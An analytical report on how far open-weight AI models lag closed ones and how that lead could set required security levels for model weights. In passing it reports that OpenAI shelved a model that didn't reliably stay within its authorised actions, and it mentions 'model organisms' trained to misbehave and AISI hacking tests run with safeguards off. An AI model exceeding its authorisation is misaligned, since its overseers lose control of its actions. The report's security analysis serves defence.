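The US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the success of Moonshot's K3 but accounts for nowhere near all of it. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind whom The Decoder quotes, also thinks distillation alone can't explain the results.

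Size is another explanation. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), making it the largest open-weight model so far. thezvi expects that Moonshot won't be able to repeat such an increase for a while. If he is right, some of K3's progress was a one-time gain.

The Decoder argues that K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation of distillation. This is plausible because a closed service that refuses to write exploits gives an imitator few examples to learn from. But a developer that trained its model independently could get the same results by putting more work into ordinary coding than into hacking, so they are weak evidence of distillation.

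### Why old and new tests give different gaps

A test works best when some models can solve its tasks and others can't. CAISI's statistical method, which comes from the study of school exams, makes this precise. It assumes that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

Suppose the best open-weight model has an ability of 2 and the best closed model 3. Their scores then depend heavily on the test:

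| Test | Difficulty *δ* | Open-weight model | Closed model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old test that has become easy | −2 | 98% | 99% | 1 |
| A test suited to current models | 2.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| A new test that is still very hard | 5 | 5% | 12% | 7 |

The difference in ability is the same in all three rows, but anyone who kept using the old test would conclude that the open-weight model had caught up. This may be partly why DeepSeek V4 Pro looked so close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics, where both scored near 100%.

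New tests have the opposite problem of being too hard for old models. yaroslavvb notes that models from 2023 score so low on today's tests that their ranking is mostly noise. A lag for 2023 calculated from those scores could be wrong by many months.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, therefore divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, and use different benchmarks for each, drawn from that period. For 2023, for instance, they compare Meta's open-weight Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on school mathematics, trivia and short programming problems.

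Epoch, CAISI and Artificial Analysis's Progress Index instead estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. They compare the difficulty of old and new tests using the scores of models that took both. This method removes most of the distortion from ceilings and floors, but it still reduces many different skills to one number and can't separate real ability from tuning to public tests.

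Epoch recalculates its whole index as new data arrive, so old scores can move by a few points, according to Globaia, which charts the index. In October 2025, Epoch compared the 7-point open-weight gap to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 table, those two models are less than 3 points apart. The open-weight gap's apparent growth from 7 to 8 points is therefore too small to be meaningful.

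Gaps on the Intelligence Index are even harder to compare over time, because Artificial Analysis replaces its tests in each new version. The best open-weight model was 9 points behind in June 2026, 3 points behind in Mozilla's September report and 11 to 12 points behind in December. Version 5 re-scored only the newest models, so nobody can use it to tell how much of this change was real. When datamager wrote, only two of the tests were too hard for the best models. He suggests always keeping at least three that are, and replacing tests that developers will probably master within six months.

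### Is the gap closing?

An industry executive told NDTV that the gap was shrinking exponentially and would soon disappear. AISI's estimate of the gap did fall, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. But Epoch's estimate for general capabilities rose from 3 months to 4, and its estimate for hacking in October was 6–7 months.

Cloutier and colleagues offer a better explanation of these mixed results. A closed developer makes a research advance and jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and the gap narrows until the next advance. Cloutier and colleagues also find that open-weight developers have matched the first closed model of each new period in half the time they needed in the previous one. This finding rests on only three periods, and matching a period's first closed model is easier than matching the best closed model available, which has usually improved by then.

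The gap also follows a shorter cycle set by the timing of releases. As thezvi puts it, Chinese developers look one day further behind every day they don't release a model, and then suddenly seem to catch up. If an open-weight model is 64 days behind when it appears and the next one comes 90 days later with the same lag, the gap grows to 154 days before the second release and averages 109. People tend to compare models on the day of a big open-weight release, when the gap is smallest.

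thezvi also thinks that the months themselves have become "denser", with more progress in each. A lag that falls from eight months to six can then still be a larger difference in what the models can do.

### The range by field

| Field | Lag that the evidence supports | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | About 2 months on the day of a strong release, otherwise mostly 4 to 8 | Raschka for the low end; Epoch AI for 4 to 6; CAISI for up to 8 |
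| Narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
| Whole network attacks | About 7 months, or more for some models | AISI |
| Hacking overall | 4 to 7 months | CAISI for the low end; Epoch AI for 6 to 7 |
| Rewriting software on a private test | More than 4 months | CAISI |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months | Epoch AI, from a test of furniture assembly |

The longer estimates of the lag in general ability deserve more weight because they come from tests that developers couldn't prepare for. In hacking, too, the lag is longer on complete attacks than on isolated tasks, and complete attacks are closer to what a criminal wants to do.

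Biology has no comparable measurement. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. CAISI checked how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's own comparison from 2025, in which a fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests less than four months after o3's release. That comparison covers one pair of models from one company and is weak evidence of the lag today.

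## How can a lead be measured when rivals' best models are undisclosed?

All these lags compare open-weight models with closed models that their developers had already let outsiders test. Companies also have models that nobody outside can test, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI companies, argues that these probably include the most capable ones. These hidden models matter a great deal if a rule is meant to keep one company or country ahead of another, but hardly at all if it is meant to stop criminals from getting models more capable than those they could download.

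### Do hidden models belong in the comparison?

In the Kestrel example, a rival laboratory has an undisclosed model that would score 80, while Kestrel scores 70 and the best open-weight model scores 58. A criminal gang can't use the undisclosed model, so it would gain 12 points by stealing Kestrel, whatever the undisclosed model would score. The right reference for this gang is therefore the open-weight model, which anyone can test.

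The rival laboratory can also calculate that its hidden model is 22 points ahead of the open-weight one, without knowing other companies' secrets. A frontier-relative rule can therefore cover a hidden model from the day the model works, even if the rule never measures leads against hidden models.

The comparison should sometimes include a hidden model, such as when the thief is a state whose own laboratory built one. Kestrel's developer will rarely know that the state has this model, and will overestimate what the state gains from the theft if it compares Kestrel only with open-weight models.

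A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of another country's, or a company worried about its competitors, also has to include secret models when it measures a lead. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and judging that requires taking competitors' secret models into account.

A hidden model also matters to criminals if its owner is about to publish the weights. Suppose the rival laboratory plans to do so next week. Kestrel is 12 points ahead today, and from the usual 1.5 points a month its developer would forecast a remaining lead of eight months, but the lead will last only one week. A developer can therefore ignore hidden models when measuring its current lead in points over the open-weight frontier, but it has to allow for them when forecasting how many months that lead will last.

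Secrecy doesn't always keep outsiders from using a model. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release, through access the company had given a contractor. Such access is less useful than a downloaded copy of the model, because the company can cut it off.

The essay proposes that each company compare its internal models with its own best public model rather than with rivals' models. Any internal model that poses additional risk would get stronger protection, at minimum enough to stop the attackers that define SL4. The essay puts the companies' current security at roughly SL3.

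A company knows both sides of this comparison, so it could apply the rule at once. But the comparison is a poor measure of what a thief would gain. A developer with a public model that scores 50 and an internal one that scores 56 would have to protect the internal one more strongly, although anyone can download a model that scores 58. If another developer's best model is a public one that scores 74, the rule would add no protection, even though that model is well ahead of the downloadable one. The essay proposes the rule as a minimum first step alongside the thresholds in companies' existing policies, and it makes more sense as an addition to them than as a replacement.

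### How long do models stay hidden?

Companies seldom reveal when they finished a model. Outsiders can measure only the time from the first public sign of a model to its release, which gives a minimum for the delay between finishing and release.

Claude Mythos Preview became known in March 2026, when a misconfigured Anthropic publishing system exposed information about it. A limited release followed in April. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It started offering Astra to selected customers on 3 September, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

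OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had launched a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

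In October OpenAI also published more than 300 mathematical results that it credited to an internal model, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) links this model to OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

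| Model | First public sign | What followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Leak in March | Limited release in April | Less than two months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Warning on 7 August | Release to selected customers on 3 September | 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Report on 28 September | No October release; GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Five to nine weeks until the later version |
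| OpenAI's mathematics model | Claim in September | Still unreleased on 6 October | At least six days |

Astra must have been hidden for longer than 27 days, because OpenAI needed a working version to test before it could issue the warning. The figures for the other cases are too low for the same reason, and the sample includes only models that the public heard about. A month is therefore a cautious minimum for how long a leading model stays hidden, and two months or more seems quite possible.

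The White House framework could make such a delay routine. It provides for a 30-day government review before release, and Axios' *Scoop* reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A participating company would then have a nearly finished model for at least a month before the public could use it. During the review, the company would have to store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses it. The framework therefore temporarily requires weight security for "state-of-the-art" closed models, though that term is still undefined.

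Keeping a model hidden before release lengthens the time a stolen copy is valuable. If a company has a working model for *H* months before release, and an open-weight model matches it *L* months after release, a thief who steals it at the start has a better model than any available for download for *H + L* months. Most measurements of general ability support a lag of four to eight months, so if the model is hidden for one to two months, the total is five to ten months. A security rule that applied only from release would miss the first part of this period, when the thief's lead over everyone else is longest.

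Companies never release some of their models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists research versions that don't refuse requests, models built only for internal work, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. Companies also fine-tune models to find out how dangerous they could become. The strongest model in a dangerous field may be one of these versions rather than the company's flagship. The company may also never fully evaluate a small internal version, in which case even the company doesn't know how far ahead that version is.

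### Was a hidden model behind the encryption warnings of December 2026?

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Late that day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies jointly urged organisations to hurry their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The Irish Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* (2026) reports that Reuters couldn't establish what was vulnerable.

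Many people connected the warning with four papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Anthropic produced them with an undisclosed model. Its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), credits "unreleased Claude models", and *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal research version of Claude. But the main result, a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards, beats older methods only for keys much longer than anyone uses.

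A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning was about something else, but declined to name the companies that had made the discovery. The Journal's report appears in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a joint statement by the NSA and two other government bodies describes discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

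An undisclosed model probably made or helped to make this discovery, but nobody has confirmed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models that did research mathematics that autumn, so such models are obvious candidates. A company could also have used an already public model with the safeguards off, or with far more computing time than a customer would pay for. In that case the discovery would reveal little about the company's undisclosed models.

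It is also unclear how serious the discovery is. In their joint statement, the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and called it "a big deal". He told one person to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was vulnerable, which would include a huge share of encrypted data.

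If a model can find weaknesses in encryption, even a short lead could be dangerous. The NSA pointed out that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read once they can, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Someone who stole the model might use it to find the same weakness and decrypt years of stored messages, and the release of a better open-weight model a month later wouldn't undo that.

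Before the facts came out, people tried to judge the undisclosed models from rumours, which were too unreliable to base a sensible security requirement on. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces some of them. Scott Aaronson, who directs a quantum computing centre at the University of Texas, wrote on 24 November that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would all but break RSA. He didn't know how much to believe, but he was virtually certain that the laboratories had some bombshell for cryptography. Four days later an app developer repeated a rumour that one laboratory had broken RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same. Anthropic's papers then turned out not to concern RSA, but two days after that the NSA's warning made at least the bombshell plausible again.

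Sometimes a company chooses not to measure its own model fully. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. The instruction is understandable because a solution could itself do harm. But it leaves OpenAI without a full measurement of an ability that could make its weights especially valuable, and someone who stole the weights could still use them on these problems.

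### What can outsiders learn about a hidden model?

The scores of a rival's public models give a lower bound on the score of its best model. If its best public model scores 74, its best model, public or not, scores at least 74. The bound is weaker in dangerous fields, because public services refuse some requests that a test would need to include.

A company sometimes shows what an internal model can do by publishing the model's results, as OpenAI did in mathematics. This raises the lower bound on the model's capability in one field. Publication is also advertising, since the company chooses what to publish, and the results may be wrong. Tom's Hardware noted in December that nobody had verified the most famous proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in 2026.

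Outsiders can also estimate a rival's computing power. Suppose a rival's new data centre could train a model with three times the compute of its last model, and its training methods are one to two times as efficient as before. Its effective compute could then have grown three- to sixfold. That is a wide range, and Anthropic once gave up a safety buffer because it couldn't confidently convert such multiples into capability. A data centre's size also doesn't show whether the company has used it for one big training run or for serving customers.

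Announced delays give a little more information. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that in early December Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced a delay of at least six weeks before the company trains its next leading model. A rival can infer that this model will arrive later than it otherwise would have, but not how good the unreleased Claude models behind Anthropic's papers already are.

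Regulators receive some information that the public doesn't see. Under the EU code, companies report to the AI Office on a model and its risks, but the report isn't due until around the time the model goes on the European market. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, can give regulators information earlier. It requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports of safety incidents, which reveal something about a hidden model only after it has gone wrong.

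None of these laws prescribes a common test that would let an official rank the models. A risk summary may also contain little detail about individual models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, grouped internal models under model names such as Claude Opus 4.6 and didn't list each version. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites that report as an example of a company publicly taking stock of its internal models.

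Government testers are much better placed to measure a lead because they can run the same test on several companies' models. Infobae reports that AISI tested three OpenAI models, with their hacking safeguards off, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI designed the network with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI plans to test other laboratories' models on the same network.

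| Model | Result | Median cost of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 successes in 12 attempts | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 successes; a technical fault stopped the twelfth attempt | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | None |

This test clearly separates the Astra models from Sol. Success rates alone can't separate the Astra models from each other, although the costs suggest that GPT-6.2 is more efficient. AISI spent five months building and securing the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. To measure how far ahead the best model is, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails, and AISI warned that new simulations could be out of date before they are finished. The network also had no defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

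The White House framework might give US officials a similar view, but with large gaps. According to Axios, companies with less advanced systems will probably not take part, and the framework excludes open-weight models, though officials can download those. Because companies submit models close to release, officials would miss a model that a company had just trained or never meant to release. Various officials, rather than one office, would carry out the reviews, which makes consistent comparison harder.

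Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could see more. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Evaluators at one company can find out which internal model is strongest and whether the company has tested it properly. But measuring a lead requires combining results from several companies, and these pledges came from only two.

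### Could a tester reveal the lead without revealing the models?

Companies won't want their rivals to know how good their secret models are. A tester whom several of them trust could keep the scores confidential and tell each company only whether it leads, and by roughly how much. It would work like this:

1. On a fixed date, each company gives the tester access to its strongest model, released or not, on the company's own machines.
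2. The tester gives every model the same tasks, with comparable tools and computing budgets and with safeguards off.
3. The tester compares the scores in private.
4. The leading company receives a range for its lead, for example 5 to 10 points. The others learn only that they aren't in front.

If the tests run on the companies' machines, the tester never has to hold a copy of the weights. Holding several of the world's best models in one place would make the tester an obvious target.

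Suppose three companies take part, with models that score 80, 74 and 70. The tester tells the first company that it leads by 5 to 10 points. The company can work out that its best rival scores between 70 and 75, but not which rival that is. With only two participants it would know, so the method reveals less when more companies join.

Repeated tests could reveal much more. If a company knew that the best rival scored somewhere between 60 and 100, it could submit weakened versions of its model and see whether the tester still called each one the leader. Each answer would halve the range, so after five submissions the company would know the rival's score to within 1.25 points. The test date should therefore be fixed, and each company should get one submission.

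Companies could in principle compare scores without the tester. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how two people can find out who is richer without revealing how much money either has, and the same methods work for scores. But these methods can't prevent a company from entering a false score, so somebody still has to check the testing.

Testers would find it hardest to check whether a company has submitted its best model. If a large lead means expensive security, a company has a reason to hold that model back and submit a weaker one. Evaluators inside the company could compare the submission with its list of internal models and its records of training runs. Without such a check, testers would be comparing only the models that companies chose to submit.

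The answer also covers only the companies that take part. If a Chinese developer or a state laboratory stays out, "you lead" means only that the company leads the other participants. That might still help Anthropic decide whether its promise to delay applies, since it would have some evidence about its competitors. But learning that they are behind might also encourage the other companies to speed up, which is a reason to tell them as little as possible.

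### Which errors lead to too much protection, and which to too little?

Measurement errors matter more when they push the result in a known direction. The following examples measure Kestrel's lead against the open-weight reference, so its true lead is 12 points.

| What goes wrong | Kestrel's measured score | Open-weight score | Measured lead | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers don't bring out Kestrel's full ability | 64 | 58 | 6 | Too little |
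| The open-weight developer has tuned its model to the test | 70 | 63 | 7 | Too little |
| Both of these happen | 64 | 63 | 1 | Far too little |
| Testers don't bring out the open-weight model's full ability | 70 | 54 | 16 | Too much |

Together, these two ordinary errors would make Kestrel's lead seem to last less than a month instead of eight months, so Kestrel would look hardly worth stealing.

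AISI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how easily the first error could happen. Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but AISI cautioned that it might with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. A developer that took Sol's failure as proof that it couldn't break in might underprotect the model, because a thief can spend months trying other set-ups.

Missing a hidden rival has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer of the public model that scores 74 wants to know whether it leads every other company. It sees Kestrel at 70 and concludes that it is 4 points ahead, but it is actually 6 points behind the undisclosed model. If a rule ties security to being in front, the developer will protect its model too strongly.

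That protection still has some value. The company with the model that scores 80 has little to gain from stealing one that scores 74, but a criminal gang would still gain 16 points over the best model it could download. The protection is excessive only against thieves who already have the hidden model, so the error matters fairly little for a rule about criminals. It matters more for a forecast of how many months the lead will last, because the lead ends early for everybody if the hidden model's owner soon publishes it.

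Companies are more likely to understate a model's score when a high one would require more expensive security. In advertising, they want high scores and will give the model plenty of tools and time to achieve them. A regulator could look for understated scores by comparing those in a company's security assessment with those in its advertising.

The two kinds of mistake also have different costs. The $200 million upgrade is worth $360 million if three months of lead remain and $120 million if only one does. A developer that mistakes three months for one skips the upgrade and forgoes $160 million of expected net benefit. If it mistakes one month for three, it buys the upgrade and wastes $80 million. With other figures, the second mistake could be more expensive. But since other people may bear much of the harm from a theft, a developer that is unsure of its lead will be tempted to assume the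 lead is small and skip the upgrade.

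## How could a lead be turned into a required level of security?

A developer that knows its exact lead still needs a rule for how well to protect the model. A complete rule has five parts: the field in which testers compare models, the reference model, the length of the lead, the security level for each length, and the condition for lowering protection. Each published proposal supplies only some of these parts.

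### A rule with all five parts

This invented rule shows how the parts fit together:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Field | Hacking and biological weapons, compared separately |
| Reference model | The best open-weight model in that field |
| Lead | Forecast number of months until an open-weight model catches up |
| Required level | SL2 for less than two months, SL3 for two to ten months, SL4 for more than ten |
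| Lowering protection | An open-weight model has been at least as good for three months, and an outside tester has confirmed it |

The limits of two and ten months come from the earlier cost calculation for Kestrel, which assumed $2 billion of extra harm a month. The $200 million upgrade was worth $120 million for each month of lead, so it paid for itself if the lead was at least about 1.7 months. Suppose that this upgrade takes the developer from SL2 to SL3, and that going on to SL4 costs another $600 million and cuts the chance of theft from 4% to 1%. That second upgrade is worth only $60 million for each month of lead, so it pays for itself if the lead is at least ten months.

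In general, if the extra harm is *h* dollars a month, an upgrade that costs *C* and cuts the chance of theft from *p₁* to *p₂* is worth buying once the lead exceeds

*m = C / [(p₁ − p₂) × h]*

months. If the extra harm is $10 billion a month instead of $2 billion, the limit for SL4 falls from ten months to two. Each field therefore needs its own scale, because a short lead in one field can be more dangerous than a long lead in another.

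The chances of theft are the least certain numbers in this calculation. If SL4 cut the chance from 4% to only 3%, the limit would be 30 months. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who worked on RAND's security levels, says standard industry practice cannot stop the most capable states, but he thinks the claim that nothing can stop them is slightly overstated. That leaves a lot of room for disagreement about what SL4 or SL5 would achieve.

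### What published proposals supply

Researchers have already worked out rules based on a model's distance from the leader, but they measure that distance in compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models developers will release within a factor of about 3, 10 or 30 of the largest training run to date. For the factor of ten, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, but they expect the total number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations to grow from 7 at the end of 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028. A regulator could plan its workload more easily with a threshold that moves with the largest training run, although the 90% range for the factor of ten is still wide in 2028, at 7 to 35 new models.

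Kumar and Manning suggest this threshold for reporting and transparency duties, not for weight security, where a factor of ten would probably be too wide. At the growth rate they cite, four to five times a year, the largest training run grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months. But open-weight models mostly match closed ones in general ability within four to eight months. A company that had to guard a model until the largest run was ten times bigger would still be doing so 9 to 16 months after people could download an equally good one. A factor of about three takes nine or ten months, which is much closer to the lag of open-weight models.

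*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compares two ways of keeping a threshold up to date. A regulator can revise a fixed number, or the threshold can move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. Heim and Koessler would let regulators adjust even an automatic threshold as people learn more about which models are dangerous.

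Heim and Koessler treat compute as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look. Their work concerns weight security only indirectly, through the EU AI Act, which requires cybersecurity for models above its compute threshold. They suggest that capability thresholds could then determine how strict the measures must be. They are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, because specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models and depend more on good data. A rule that compares models in biology would therefore need to be based on tests of their capabilities.

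The EU code of practice and the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* both concern weight security directly. The code gives a reference model and a condition for lowering protection, and the essay gives a level of at least SL4 for some internal models. But neither makes the level depend on how long the lead will last.

### A developer that is always ahead

Suppose a developer releases a better model every two months, and an open-weight model matches each one four months after its release. Leaving aside the waiting period in the example rule, its first four models would fare like this:

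| Date | Models ahead, with months of lead left | Model that loses its lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A (4) | None |
| 1 March | B (4), A (2) | None |
| 1 May | C (4), B (2) | A |
| 1 July | D (4), C (2) | B |

From March on, two of the developer's models are always ahead. The newest model's lead shrinks from four months to two, and then a newer model replaces it with a lead of four months. Under the example rule, the newest model always needs SL3, so the developer can relax protection only for its older models.

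If a developer releases a better model every *r* months and the lag is *L* months, an average of *L / r* of its models are ahead at any time. If *r* is smaller than *L*, its newest model's lead never falls below *L − r*. With the usual lags in general ability, a leading company that releases a better model every two or three months would therefore always be ahead. With a lag of four months, a company that releases one every six months would be ahead for four months and then have no lead for two, so its duties would repeatedly lapse and return.

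Relaxing the protection of older models is still useful. After two years, the developer would be guarding two models instead of the 12 it would guard under a fixed capability threshold that all its models pass. It could let more employees work with the ten older models, or let customers run them on their own machines. But guarding two models costs much more than a sixth of what guarding 12 does, because the same secure buildings and vetted staff protect all of them.

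The example rule also leads this developer to spend too little. None of its models has a ten-month lead, so the rule never requires SL4. But the $600 million upgrade would protect 12 models in two years. Even counting only the two months when each model is the newest, the upgrade is worth 12 × 2 × $60 million, or $1.44 billion, if the chances of theft are the same for each model. A spy who has spent a year getting into the company's network can also wait for the next model. For a developer that expects to stay ahead, the required level should therefore depend on how long it will have some model ahead, not just on how long each model's lead lasts.

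### How long does strong security take to build?

The leading companies might not have to build much to meet a requirement of SL3, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts their current security at roughly that level. Thiergart (2025) was a little less optimistic in *Security*, a talk that May, where she guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and working towards a solid SL3.

The higher levels take much longer to reach. RAND writes that SL4 needs critical protections in hardware, which may require companies to change how they set up data centres. For SL5, it warns that some of the work "may require years". It doesn't give a number of years for each level.

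Others have given more specific timelines for SL5. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, cited an estimate from RAND's interim report of up to five years of research, though he said he didn't know enough to judge it. In 2025 Thiergart wanted American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years, preferably sooner. The 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues aims for 2028 or 2029, with up to six more months to activate SL5. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a national programme lasting two to three years.

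AI Lab Watch, a blog on AI companies' safety practices, argues that a company can't start operating at SL5 on the day it needs to, and that getting there in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

These estimates are less independent than they look. IFP's proposal comes from people who helped define SL5 at RAND, and AI Lab Watch relies on impressions from conversations with security experts. Some of the numbers are targets, and people often miss targets. But even the optimistic estimates are much longer than the time an open-weight model takes to catch up.

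Much of the delay comes from buildings and chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, chip makers need years to develop new security features, and AI companies can influence a chip only while its maker is still designing it. AI Lab Watch expects AI to greatly speed up some other security work, so it suggests companies start with work that AI won't speed up much.

Suppose the developer that releases a model every two months orders an SL5 facility on the day of one release, and the work takes two years. By the time the facility opens, the developer has released 11 more models and open-weight models have matched all but the newest of the 12, so the facility can't protect the lead of the model that prompted the order. Even a finished facility would come too late if the developer waited until a model's release to switch it on, because switching it on can take six months and the model's lead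 lasts four.

### What does a developer have to forecast?

To decide whether to build the facility, the developer has to predict, at least two to three years in advance, whether it will have models far enough ahead, in a dangerous enough field, to justify it. The developer doesn't have to predict when an open-weight model will match any particular model of its own. But if open-weight developers catch up for good before the facility opens, the facility will prevent little harm, because stolen models would add little to the harm that open-weight models already make possible.

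Deciding to switch the facility on requires a shorter forecast, but one about a specific model. Because thieves can steal partly trained weights, the facility has to be running before the model becomes better than anything people can download, which may happen during training. If training takes three months and the developer keeps the finished model hidden for another month, protecting it from the start of training means deciding ten months before release. Nobody can test the model at that point, so the developer has to predict its capabilities from the planned training run and earlier models.

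A rule could therefore separate the duty to build strong security from the duty to use it. A developer that had been ahead for most of the past year and planned to stay ahead would have to start preparing for the higher security levels. It would only have to use them for models with a long enough or dangerous enough lead. IFP and AI Lab Watch both recommend creating the option of SL5 first. IFP argues that having the option wouldn't by itself slow AI progress, although it expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need tens of billions of dollars. AI Lab Watch expects operating at SL5 to slow development and put a company that did it alone at a disadvantage.

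If the forecast is wrong, a small shared facility could help. IFP proposes pilot facilities that could take in models whose importance became clear only after training. These facilities could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch, and moving a model into one wouldn't retrieve a copy already stolen.

### What if every company says it is behind?

If a rule applied only to the best model, several companies with similar models could each claim that a rival was ahead, and none would strengthen its security. Undisclosed models would make the claim hard to disprove. A rule that measures the lead over the best open-weight model avoids this problem, because all of these companies can be ahead of that model at once. If a rule has to compare companies with each other, it can cover every model within some distance of the best one. Kumar and Manning's factor of ten would do that, but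 it would also cover some models that are no longer worth stealing.

A company could also understate its model's abilities. An outside evaluator could test the model instead, and the company would have to protect it until the results were in. RAND similarly suggests that companies could protect potentially risky models by default until they have been assessed. The evaluator would need skilled staff and access to unreleased models, and slow testing would leave some companies paying for security they didn't need.

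The judge would also have to check the security itself, and common standards would make that easier. In its agenda for a workshop on data-centre security, the US standards agency NIST (2026) lists talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 standard and a framework from CAISI. NIST also invited comments on a draft of its own until 25 September 2026. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, from the law firm Wiley, NIST's security publications have often become part of what regulators expect.

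AI Lab Watch proposes a less demanding step that needs no judge. Each company would publish the security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and admit when it fell short. This wouldn't make anyone more secure, but a company would find it harder to present a choice made under competitive pressure as good enough.

### What if someone publishes a model to weaken others' security?

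A state that wants to steal a closed model with unusually strong hacking skills could publish an open-weight model that scores higher overall but is poor at hacking. Under a rule that compares overall scores, the closed model's developer could then relax its security, which would make the theft easier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking skills were deliberately reduced, may already be uneven in this way, though there is no sign that Moonshot wanted to weaken anyone's security.

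Comparing models separately in each field prevents this trick, because the closed model is still ahead in hacking. But it requires more testing, and fewer models will qualify for lighter protection, since a developer has to meet the highest level that any field requires. It also depends on a good test in each field, and nobody has yet measured the open-weight lag as well in biology as in hacking.

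A company might also publish a model to end its own security duties. If the published model is at least as good as the company's closed models in every dangerous field, thieves have little reason to steal the closed ones, so lighter security makes sense. The danger then comes from the publication. A security rule can't prevent that, so a government that wanted to would need a separate rule on publishing weights.

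### What if one release lowers many duties at once?

If the best open-weight score jumps from 58 to 71, the developers of Kestrel and every other closed model below 71 may be able to relax their security the same day. But that score may overstate the open-weight model's abilities, as V4 Pro's scores did on the tests that DeepSeek chose. By the time testers correct the score, companies may already have moved the weights to less secure machines or given more employees access to them.

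A waiting period gives testers time to check. In the example of the developer that is always ahead, a three-month wait extends each model's protection from four months to seven, so the developer has to guard three or four models at a time instead of two. The wait should apply only to lowering protection, because a delay in raising it would leave a new model exposed while its lead is longest.

Updating the reference model only once a quarter would take less work. Kumar and Manning describe a similar arrangement, in which a regulator uses the largest model at the start of a three-month period to decide which new models to cover. For open-weight models, this would delay reductions in security by about six weeks on average. Nobody can recall published weights, so the best downloadable model can only get better, and an outdated reference leads to too much protection rather than too little.

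### What if the rule lets dangerous models through?

Mistakenly lowering security can do permanent harm. If a thief copies a model during one week of weak security, strengthening security the next week won't get the copy back. An unnecessary week of strong security only costs money and slows some work.

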